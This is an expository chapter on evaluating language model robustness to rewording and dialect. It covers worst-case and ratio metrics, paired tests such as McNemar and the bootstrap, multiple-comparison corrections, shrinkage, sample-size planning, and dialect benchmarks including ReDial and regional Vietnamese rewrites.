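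*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested models only on fluent rewordings with the same meaning, because trouble with misspellings is easy to excuse. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small set of everyday requests, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answer with its own and estimated the probability that the model's was better, so 50% means the two are equally good. For each query, Cao and colleagues recorded the lowest, highest and average result over the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each of these over all queries. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the seven models.

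| Model | Original wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 39.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.6 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.6 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 29.2 |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the column. Llama-2-70b-chat scores 2.7 points higher than Gemma-1.1-7b-it with the original wording but 1.9 points lower on average across wordings. A benchmark with one wording per query would have shown only the first result.

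The figure of 9.4% for Llama-2-70b-chat is based on the worst of eleven wordings for each query. The worst wording differs from query to query, so the figure doesn't describe any particular way of writing, and a user would experience it only by choosing the worst wording every time. Cao and colleagues intended it as a lower bound. The average of 29.2% is a better guide to what most users would have got.

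They also tried to predict which wording would be the worst, but largely failed. The three Llama models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of the queries, and all seven models did for almost none. They could not identify the worst wording from a model's internal states or from *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. A tester who wants to find the worst case therefore has to run every wording on every model.

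### A ratio of averages for agents

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, chose a measure of a different type for their 2026 study of agents. Their prompt score is a retention ratio with an upper limit:

prompt score = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / baseline accuracy, 1)

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. Two more ratios of the same form measured how well the agents coped with simulated tool failures, such as timeouts, and with changes to their environment, such as renamed data fields or a new date format. The overall robustness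 score is the average of the three ratios.

Most agents coped well with tool failures and environment changes, but they differed much more in how they handled reworded prompts. For GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists tool-failure scores of at least 0.95 for all but one agent and environment-change scores of at least 0.91 for every agent, while scores for reworded prompts range from 0.66 to 1.00. Rewording hurt most of the leading models less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to the same few permitted actions, while on GAIA a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different web search.

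GPT-5.5 fits this explanation. Its prompt score was 1.000 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but 0.91 on GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives its accuracy as 62.8%. The older GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the original τ-bench tasks and had a prompt score of 0.872, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These figures imply a drop of almost 8 points, equivalent to two of the test's 26 tasks.

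The ratio describes robustness separately from accuracy, as intended, but it leaves out most of the information in the other measures. The company's assistant would get a prompt score of 0.89. An assistant that scored 80 under all four conditions would also get 0.89, although none of its user groups would have a 28-point loss. The score is also the same whether strict accuracy is 20% or 62%.

The limit of 1 also hides improvements. If rewording raised an agent's accuracy from 60% to 66%, the ratio would be 1.10, but the prompt score would be 1.00, the same as if nothing had changed. Such a gain may mean that the original wording made the agent look worse than it is, or that the paraphrases made the tasks easier, as paraphrases written by a model sometimes do. GPT-5.5's score of 1.000 on τ-bench could reflect no change or a gain of any size. The limit also distorts averages over several benchmarks.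 An agent whose accuracy doesn't depend on wording might by chance get ratios of 0.95 on one benchmark and 1.05 on another. The average should be 1, but it is 0.975 because the limit lowers the 1.05 to 1.

Averaging the three ratios can also hide a large loss in one of them. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA solved 68.5% of the original tasks but had a prompt score of 0.77, meaning it solved almost a quarter fewer tasks when the wording changed. Because its scores for tool failures and environment changes were 0.99 and 0.98, its average robustness score was still 0.91.

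Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. An average can also hide a wording that makes an agent useless for some of its users, though this is usually less serious than a catastrophe. They advise people who use their scores to examine the individual metrics that matter for their application. Publishing the accuracy for each of the five paraphrases would let those people examine individual wordings too.

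### How worst-case figures and small drops can mislead

The worst case also has weaknesses, most obviously that it depends on which conditions are tested. If the company had left out Singapore English, it would have reported a worst-case drop of 6 points. Adding conditions can only raise the worst-case drop and lower strict accuracy, even though the model stays the same. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each wording, and its failures are independent across wordings, its strict accuracy is 66% over four wordings, 35% over ten and 12% over twenty. The largest of many noisy drops also tends to overstate the true worst-case drop.

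Worst-case figures from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable. Testers should fix the list in advance, as Krishnamachari advises for any test, and run the same list on every model. Cao and colleagues checked that ten paraphrases were enough for a stable measure of the variation, and other testers can check how much their own result changes as they add conditions. Testers should also avoid building the list from one model's failures. The worst wordings differ from model to model, so such a list would make the other models look more robust than they are. Even with a good list, a worst-case drop of 28 points means only that no tested condition caused a larger drop, and an untested one still might.

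A small drop can also mislead, because a model with a low baseline has fewer points to lose. The company's assistant falls from 90 to 62, while a weaker one that falls from 65 to 60 loses only 5 points. Speakers of Singapore English are still slightly better off with the company's assistant. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small models on school science questions. On the harder set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a baseline of 89% and Mistral-7B-Instruct one of 75%. Both lost between 6 and 10 points when the questions were paraphrased, so a reader who saw only the drops would think the two models were about equally good.

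Ratios do not solve this problem. One agent on the GAIA leaderboard has a perfect prompt score of 1.00 but solves only 34.4% of the original tasks, while an agent with a score of 0.77 still solves about 53% of the reworded ones. The agent with the worst prompt score, 0.66, has an accuracy of 12.9% and loses only about 4 points when the tasks are reworded, compared with about 16 for the agent with 0.77.

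The same floor complicates comparisons between model sizes. Cao and colleagues inferred that larger models were not more robust, because the standard deviation of the results over the eleven wordings was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 16.3 for the 13-billion version and 15.6 for the 70-billion version. But the smallest model also had the lowest average, which left it less room to vary. Dividing each standard deviation by the model's average gives 0.68, 0.68 and 0.53, so the largest model varied least relative to its average.

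The answer to all of these cases is to report the baseline and the score under each condition next to any drop or ratio. For multiple-choice questions, it also helps to subtract what guessing would achieve:

adjusted retention = (score − chance score) / (baseline − chance score)

If the company's questions had four options each, guessing would get 25 right, and the retention for Singapore English would fall from 0.69 to (62 − 25)/(90 − 25), or 0.57. The baseline must also be sound. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the team's agents could reach the GAIA answers through a stored file and online copies of the benchmark, and that the team closed these routes before the final version. An agent that reads the answer from a file will give it however the question is worded, so a leak can make the agent seem more capable and more robust.

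Finally, a rare condition may not deserve the same weight as a common one. If the company knows how often each form occurs, it can weight the drops accordingly:

weighted mean drop = sum of (share of requests × drop)

If 40% of the altered requests are casual, 35% are formal, 24% contain typing errors and 1% are in Singapore English, the weighted mean drop is 4 points instead of 10. The weighted mean is a much better forecast of the company's extra failures.

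The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours and so do not dismiss rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent acting without supervision has to meet a higher standard than one whose work a person checks. A company could accept a 28-point drop in a tool that drafts replies for its staff but not in one that issues refunds by itself.

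It also matters whether a rare condition affects everyone occasionally or the same people every time. If the 28-point drop came from passing trains, each customer would experience it now and then, and the weighted mean would describe their experience fairly. But speakers of a dialect use it in every request. Out of a million altered requests, 10,000 would be in Singapore English, and the drop would cause about 2,800 additional failures, all among the same small group of customers. For conditions tied to a group of people, the company should also report that group's own score, however small its share of the traffic.

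## Telling a real loss from chance

Suppose an assistant answers 85% of 400 test questions correctly in their original wording and 81.75% in casual wording, a drop of 3.25 points, or 13 questions. Some difference would probably appear even if casual wording had no effect, because the model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Whether chance could plausibly explain a drop of 13 questions depends largely on how the tester compares the two scores.

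### Comparing each item with itself

If the tester had used different sets of 400 questions for the original and casual wordings, the second set might have been harder. The *standard error* measures how far a result typically lies from the value that an unlimited number of questions would give. For the difference between two separate samples, it would be about 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, so it would run from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 8.4. Because that interval includes zero, the tester could not rule out that the casual wording had no effect.

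Asking the same 400 questions in both wordings makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason in a formula, where A and B are the scores on an item in the two conditions:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the items that are hard in one condition are also hard in the other, as is usually the case when one model answers two versions of each question.

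Suppose 20 answers changed from right to wrong, 7 changed from wrong to right and 373 did not change. The standard error of the drop is only 1.3 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.8 points. To get the same precision from separate samples, the tester would need about 1,670 questions in each.

Pairing also helps when comparing different models, though usually less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated how far apart the scores of two typical models must be for the difference to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The estimate was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many answers per problem.

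### The exact McNemar test

When every answer is either right or wrong, Krishnamachari recommends McNemar's test for comparing results on the same items. It uses only the items that changed, because the other 373 favour neither wording. If wording makes no difference, each of the 27 changed questions is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 7 or fewer heads in 27 tosses is:

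[C(27,0) + C(27,1) + … + C(27,7)] / 2^27 = 1,285,624 / 134,217,728 ≈ 0.0096

Here C(27,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 27 questions. Doubling the result accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction and gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.019. If casual wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2% of such tests. This is below the usual 5% limit, so the tester can call the drop significant, but it doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that the drop is real.

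The p-value depends on how many answers changed as well as on the size of the drop. If 113 questions had turned wrong and 100 had turned right, the drop would still be 3.25 points, but the p-value would be about 0.41. A shortcut is to divide the difference of 13 by √27 and look up the result in a normal distribution. This gives a p-value of 0.012, which is somewhat too small, so the exact calculation is better when few items change.

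A result that is not significant does not show that a model is robust. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, 5 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The 3-point drop is not significant (p = 0.45), but the confidence interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8. Krishnamachari advises supporting a claim of robustness by deciding in advance how large a loss counts as negligible, say 2 points, and then checking that the whole interval stays within that margin.

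### The paired bootstrap for repeated runs

If the tester runs each question five times, an item's score can be 0.6 or 0.8 instead of just right or wrong, and McNemar's test no longer applies. The *paired bootstrap* handles such scores:

1. Average the runs of each item in each condition, and subtract to get one drop per item.
2. Draw 400 items at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
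3. Average the drops of the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

The repeated draws imitate collecting many new test sets. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because a formula gives the standard error directly from the same item-level drops. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as the retention ratio.

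When resampling results, the tester has to draw whole items, including all their runs and variants. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. If 100 questions have four paraphrases each and the model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the 400 results contain only 100 independent observations. Treating them as 400 independent observations makes the standard error half as large as it should be.

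The same problem arises when several questions share a document. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating every question as independent and 1.34 points when grouping questions by passage.

### Why the worst condition looks worse than it is

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten conditions, and the tester measures each condition on 200 independent items. The standard error of each score is

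√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

If a model's true accuracy is 80% under each of ten conditions, the lowest of its ten measured scores will be, on average, about 1.54 standard errors below that, or near 75.6%. The tester would therefore report a worst-case drop of more than 4 points from the true baseline, even though none of the conditions lowers accuracy.

The exaggeration grows when there are fewer items per condition or more conditions. With 50 items per condition, the lowest of ten scores would average about 71%. With 200 items per condition and 40 conditions, the lowest score would average about 74%. If all conditions use the same items, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the exaggeration but does not usually eliminate it.

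The simplest remedy is to find the worst condition on one half of the items and measure its drop on the other half. In the example, the lowest score on the first 100 items would average about 74%, but the same condition would average 80% on the second 100, because bad luck on the first half does not affect the second. All variants of an item must stay in the same half. However, each half has only 100 items, which raises the standard error to 4 points, and the condition that scores lowest on the first half may not be the true worst one. The second half still gives a fair estimate of the chosen condition's drop, but the true worst-case drop may be larger.

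### Correcting for the number of tests

Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when no condition has any effect, since 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but can detect more real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Only the results before that point count as significant.

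The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Krishnamachari recommends for long lists of tests, controls a different kind of error. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported losses to 5%. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are as follows and the other six are above 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
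|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |

One loss is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and all four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The McNemar p-value of 0.019 was significant as a single planned test but would not be under Holm's correction if it were one of ten tests. Holm suits a public claim that a model fails speakers of a particular dialect. A developer who wants a list of conditions to investigate can accept a few false leads and use Benjamini–Hochberg.

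A similar correction works for confidence intervals. Ten intervals at the 99.5% level, each extending 2.81 standard errors to either side, have at least a 95% chance of all containing their true values. That guarantee also covers the interval for whichever condition looks worst.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

Correcting the p-values doesn't change the estimated drops, so a tiny group can still show the largest drop by chance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly groups shrink when a tester combines several traits. Its evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients included only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

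*Shrinkage* pulls each noisy score towards a value predicted from the other groups. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this formula:

estimate = w × (group's own score) + (1 − w) × (predicted score), with w = A / (A + σ²)

σ² is the squared standard error of the group's own score, and A measures how much the true scores differ from their predictions. Suppose a dialect group scores 62% on 50 questions, the prediction is the overall average of 80%, and true scores typically lie 5 points from it. Then w is about 0.35 and the estimate is 74%. With 1,000 questions, w rises to 0.91 and the estimate is about 64%, close to the group's own score.

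Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on four small language models by drawing samples from large datasets and comparing the estimates with the results on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the method's estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than each group's plain average.

Shrinkage improves estimates on average over many groups, but if a model really does fail one small dialect group badly, shrinkage will make the failure look milder. The tester should publish the group's own score and number of items next to the shrunken estimate, and collect more items for the group if possible.

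### Measures of gaps between groups

Chance inflates measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, as well as the worst score. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six such measures, including the gap between the best and worst group, the largest deviation from the average, the mean absolute deviation and the variance. All six were too high on average.

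The reason is easiest to see with two groups that have the same true accuracy. The measured difference between them is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages zero. But the size of the gap ignores the sign, so it can never be negative, and its average is above zero. Lum and colleagues prove this for the deviation measures with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. For the variance they derive the exact amount of the excess:

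expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group scores

They also simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overestimated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A tester who compares the differences among 40 language groups with those among 15 age groups could therefore conclude that language matters more, even if the true differences are the same.

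Based on the formula for the variance, a tester can correct the measured variance by subtracting the average squared standard error and replacing a negative result with zero. In the example of ten equally good conditions, the measured variance would average 8 squared points, or 2.8 × 2.8, and the correction would remove all of it. This correction applies only to the variance, so for the gap between the best and worst group, a tester can instead use half of the items to choose the two groups and the other half to measure their gap.

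Bootstrapping the corrected variance brings the bias back, because resampling adds its own noise to the noise already in the estimates. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of noise in every resample. They tested the 95% intervals in simulations with 100 groups of about 50 people each. When the groups truly differed and had unequal sizes, the intervals contained the true variance in 10% of simulations without a correction, 60% with the single correction and 93% with the double correction. When all groups performed equally well, the intervals without the double correction never contained the true variance of zero.

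The correction changed the conclusion on real data as well. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it recognised high earners in different age and racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated significant differences by both age and race, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up only 0.1% of the test data. The differences may still exist, but the data were too sparse to establish them.

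### The model's own randomness

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, notes that a model's scores from two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Testers can also use repeated baseline runs to check their analysis. They treat one of the runs as if its inputs had been altered, and if the analysis regularly finds a significant drop, it is faulty.

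Testers sometimes lower the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. It can also turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.

Randomness and sensitivity to wording can produce the same average. Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their attempts at a task. One succeeds half of the time on every variant, while the other always succeeds on some variants and always fails on the rest. Only the second is sensitive to wording. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, express the difference in a formula. If p is the success probability on a randomly chosen variant and μ is its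 average, then

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + ν

where σ² is the variance of p between variants, and ν is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a variant. For the first agent, σ² is 0 and ν is 0.25. For the second, the values are reversed.

To separate real differences between variants from chance, a tester has to run at least some variants more than once. With K runs per variant, the measured success rates have an expected variance of σ² + ν/K, where σ² is the real variance between variants and ν is the average variance between runs of the same variant. The tester estimates ν from the repeated runs and subtracts ν/K. Wang estimated a similar quantity, the variance of the difference between two models across maths questions, from five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

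### Many variants or many repeats

A tester who only wants the average success rate should not repeat variants at all. With N variants and R runs in total, Mahmud and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated average is

σ²/N + ν/R

The first term shrinks only when the tester adds new variants, while the second depends only on the total number of runs. If a task gets 100 runs, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.15, the standard error is 9.7 points for 5 variants with 20 runs each, 5.9 points for 20 variants with 5 runs each, and 4.4 points for 100 variants with one run each. A single run gives a poor estimate for any one variant, but the errors cancel out over many variants and do not bias the average. If the tester also wants to know how much wording matters, a reasonable compromise is to use most runs on new variants and repeat a small sample of them.

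Mahmud and colleagues used the one-run design to test agents that repair software. They rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. They tested four models in two agent programs on two benchmarks, giving 16 configurations, with 54 issues across the two benchmarks. Each agent attempted each issue 20 times in the original code and once in each of 20 variants, for 17,280 runs in all.

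The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was significant in six. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant drop on average, so the agents evidently are sensitive to the way code is written. The ranking of the models by size of loss was less stable. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B had the smallest loss of the four models with one agent program (0.2 points) and the largest with the other (5.2 points).

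Results for single issues were much weaker. With 20 runs per condition, only a change of about 25 points or more could be significant, and just 14 of the 432 combinations of agent and issue reached that level. A 5% false-alarm rate could produce about 22 by chance, so these 14 should not count as findings unless new runs confirm them. The intervals for the averages apply only to the 54 chosen issues, because the bootstrap resampled runs but not issues.

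A tester needs more questions as well as more variants for the results to generalise to new questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for 2.7%. Running each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new prompt wordings. Wording may matter more on other tasks, and a small pilot can show how much variance each source contributes.

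### How many items are enough

The number of items depends on the smallest drop that would change a decision. If a bank expects 100,000 requests a month in Singapore English, a 3-point drop means 3,000 extra failures, and the bank may decide that anything smaller is tolerable. For one right-or-wrong answer per item and condition, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − δ²) / δ²

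where δ is the smallest drop that matters and c is the share of items expected to change in either direction, both as fractions. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of size δ. A pilot with a few dozen items gives a rough value for c. The required numbers of independent items are approximately:

| Share of items that change | 2-point drop | 3-point drop | 5-point drop |
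|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,370 | 600 | 210 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Testing ten conditions with the Bonferroni limit of 0.005 requires about 70% more items than a single test. The 400 questions in the McNemar example were somewhat too few, because with 7% of items changing, they gave only about a 70% chance of detecting a true drop of 3.25 points.

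If no more items are available, collecting several answers to each one can help. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Otherwise, the tester should solve the formula for the smallest drop that the test could reliably detect, and publish that figure. For 400 items of which 10% change, it is about 4.4 points, so a result of "no significant drop" would not settle the bank's question about a 3-point drop.

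## Dialect: making the test and what it has shown

A dialect test asks a model the same questions in two varieties of a language, so the tester needs a second version of every question. Most of the English-language research uses African American English, which has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working right now.

### Four ways to obtain dialect text

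The table shows what each method might produce from one standard sentence. The examples are invented.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard original | If he doesn't take any breaks, how long will he need to finish everything? |
| Rewriting by a speaker | If he don't take no breaks, how long it's gon' take him to wrap it all up? |
| Grammar rules | If he don't take no breaks, how long he will need to finish everything? |
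| Language model | If he ain't taking no breaks, how long he gon' need to finish everything? |
| Natural writing | Been at it since six and ain't took no break yet. |

Dialect speakers who rewrite questions use vocabulary and phrases that a list of grammar rules would miss, such as "wrap it up" for "finish". But hiring them is slow and expensive. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 people to rewrite about 1,200 questions, and the programming questions needed writers with a background in computer science. People paid to write in dialect may also use more of it than they would in an ordinary message.

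*Multi-VALUE* (2022) uses rules to insert a dialect's grammatical features into standard English text automatically. The rules draw on a database in which linguists documented 235 features across 75 varieties of English. The program always applies features that are obligatory in the dialect, and applies those of middling frequency with 60% probability and rare ones with 30%. The method costs almost nothing per question and is designed to keep the answer key valid.

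However, the rules leave the vocabulary standard and insert dialect features at an artificial rate. If ten moderately common features could appear in a passage, the program will insert about six of them, regardless of who the writer is supposed to be. A real speaker might use nearly all of them with a friend and only one or two in a message to a bank.

Dialect text made by rules also seems to stay closer to standard English than real dialect writing does. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared pairs of texts using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Pairs made by Multi-VALUE had a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means identical. Real tweets in African American English and standard versions written by people had a similarity of 0.92. The two sets cover different material, so this comparison is rough.

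A language model can change vocabulary as well as grammar, and it is almost as easy to use as rules, but the quality of the test depends on how well the model writes the dialect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continue 100 excerpts from real conversations. The models used less of the dialect than the speakers did, and their continuations were fairly uniform. Gemini with reasoning turned on was the best at identifying dialect features but used them the least. A tester who relies on a model to rewrite questions may well get a similarly mild, uniform version of the dialect, although rewriting a question is a different task from continuing a conversation.

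Natural writing is the most authentic source of dialect, but it comes without a matching standard English version or an answer key, and its topics differ from those of standard texts. Comparing dialect tweets with standard English news articles also measures a change of subject. The tweet pairs that Yang used avoid this problem because people made them by rewriting existing dialect tweets in standard English. The dialect in these pairs is real, but the test can only cover what people tweet about.

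### ReDial

Lin and colleagues built ReDial, a set of 1,216 question pairs, from seven existing tests. It has 314 programming tasks, 362 logic questions, 300 maths word problems and 240 planning problems. In a planning problem, the model has to work out how quickly someone can finish a series of steps when some can happen at the same time.

One speaker of African American English rewrote each question, and another checked that the new version sounded natural. People who did not speak the dialect then checked that it kept all the essential information. GPT-4o checked for remaining errors, but no question was rejected solely because GPT-4o had flagged it.

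Between September and December 2024, the team ran 13 models on both versions. The table lists some of these models and the percentage of tasks each one solved. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
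| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 70.6 | 59.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |

Every model except Llama-3-8B had a statistically significant drop. The average drop across all models was 6.9 points in programming, about 6 each in maths and logic, and 9 in planning. Planning scores started at only 30.2%, so the models lost almost a third of their successes there.

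GPT-4o solved 78.3% of the planning problems in standard English and 31.2% in African American English, and this gap accounts for about four fifths of its total loss. Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of this loss for GPT-4o but made GPT-4's drop larger, so it is not a dependable remedy.

Lin and colleagues also asked models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. Scores generally improved on both the dialect and standard versions, but the dialect scores were still lower than the standard scores without rephrasing. Rephrasing also made the replies longer, so dialect speakers would pay more and still get worse answers.

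Another control tested whether models do worse on dialect only because the text is unfamiliar. The team added misspellings to the standard questions until their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, exceeded that of the dialect versions. At a similar perplexity, the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, did worse on dialect than on misspelled text. Yang later found a similar pattern in nine small models, which lost 3.09 points on African American English but only 0.04 to 1.23 points on translated text or text with typing noise.

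Inserting grammatical features by rule also lowered scores, and inserting more features generally lowered them further. But even the version with the most features lowered scores less than the speakers' rewrites did, so a rule-based test may underestimate the loss. Some of the speakers' rewrites may also have been harder for reasons other than dialect. In one programming task, the rewrite included "you gon' write a python function, python_function", which GPT-4o read as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function that name.

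ReDial also has some obvious errors. In one question, an automatic replacement turned "newman conway sequence" into "newman conway python_function". Yang rebuilt the set from the original sources, corrected such errors, removed duplicates and ran newer models on it. The gap persisted in every model family and at every size tested, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 mini from 2026. With about 300 questions per task, though, a test like this reliably detects only drops of around 5 points or more in a single task, assuming a tenth of the answers change.

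### Accuracy and explanations

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert 2,850 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 1,333 logic questions into dialect. Their prompt described 11 grammatical features with examples and left out phonetic spellings such as "dat". They gave the converted questions to seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 Turbo.

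Accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and technology, and 4 in logic. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science. When the team converted the dialect questions back into standard English, 93.7% still had their original meaning. Even if the other 6.3% had become unanswerable, a model that normally gets 80% right would have lost only about 5 points, so faulty conversion can't explain most of the larger drops.

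The models replied in standard English in both conditions, so the team could compare their explanations using the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with shorter sentences and words. The score rose for all seven models when the question was in African American English. For GPT-4 Turbo, it rose from 40.5 to 48.5. Explanations for dialect questions also contained more pronouns, more words about social life and positive feelings, and more tentative language.

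Simpler explanations are not necessarily worse, and a student may prefer them. The shift could also be a reaction to informality, since many of the same features would make a question look casual. Asking casual questions in standard English as a control would have helped separate the effects of dialect and informality. The loss of consistency is easier to interpret. When the team asked 100 questions ten times each, GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied more when the questions were in dialect, and its average accuracy fell from 88% to 76%.

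Zhou and colleagues combined several instructions in the prompt, including one to answer as an expert teacher and one to recognise the dialect. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's dialect gap on MMLU from 10.7 points to 4.8 without lowering its score in standard English.

Other English dialects have received less attention. EnDive, a 2025 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, covers five under-represented dialects and draws on 12 datasets. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests with EnDive also showed consistent drops in performance.

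### Vietnamese and Bengali

Tran and colleagues took 400 questions in standard Vietnamese and had people from six regions rewrite each one. They tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. The average drop was 2.8 points, but it varied greatly by region and task. The table gives the drops in points, averaged over the models. Negative numbers are gains.

| Region | Multiple choice | Logical inference | Finding an answer in a passage | Recognising emotion | Average |
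|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Southern | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Thanh Hoa | 3.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 3.3 | 1.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| South-Central | 2.1 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Standard written Vietnamese is close to the northern variety, which probably explains why northern rewrites did not hurt performance. Performance fell most on finding an answer in a passage, where the question was in dialect but the passage stayed in standard Vietnamese, so a model had to match words across the two varieties. The same mismatch arises when someone uses dialect to ask a company's chatbot about its official documents.

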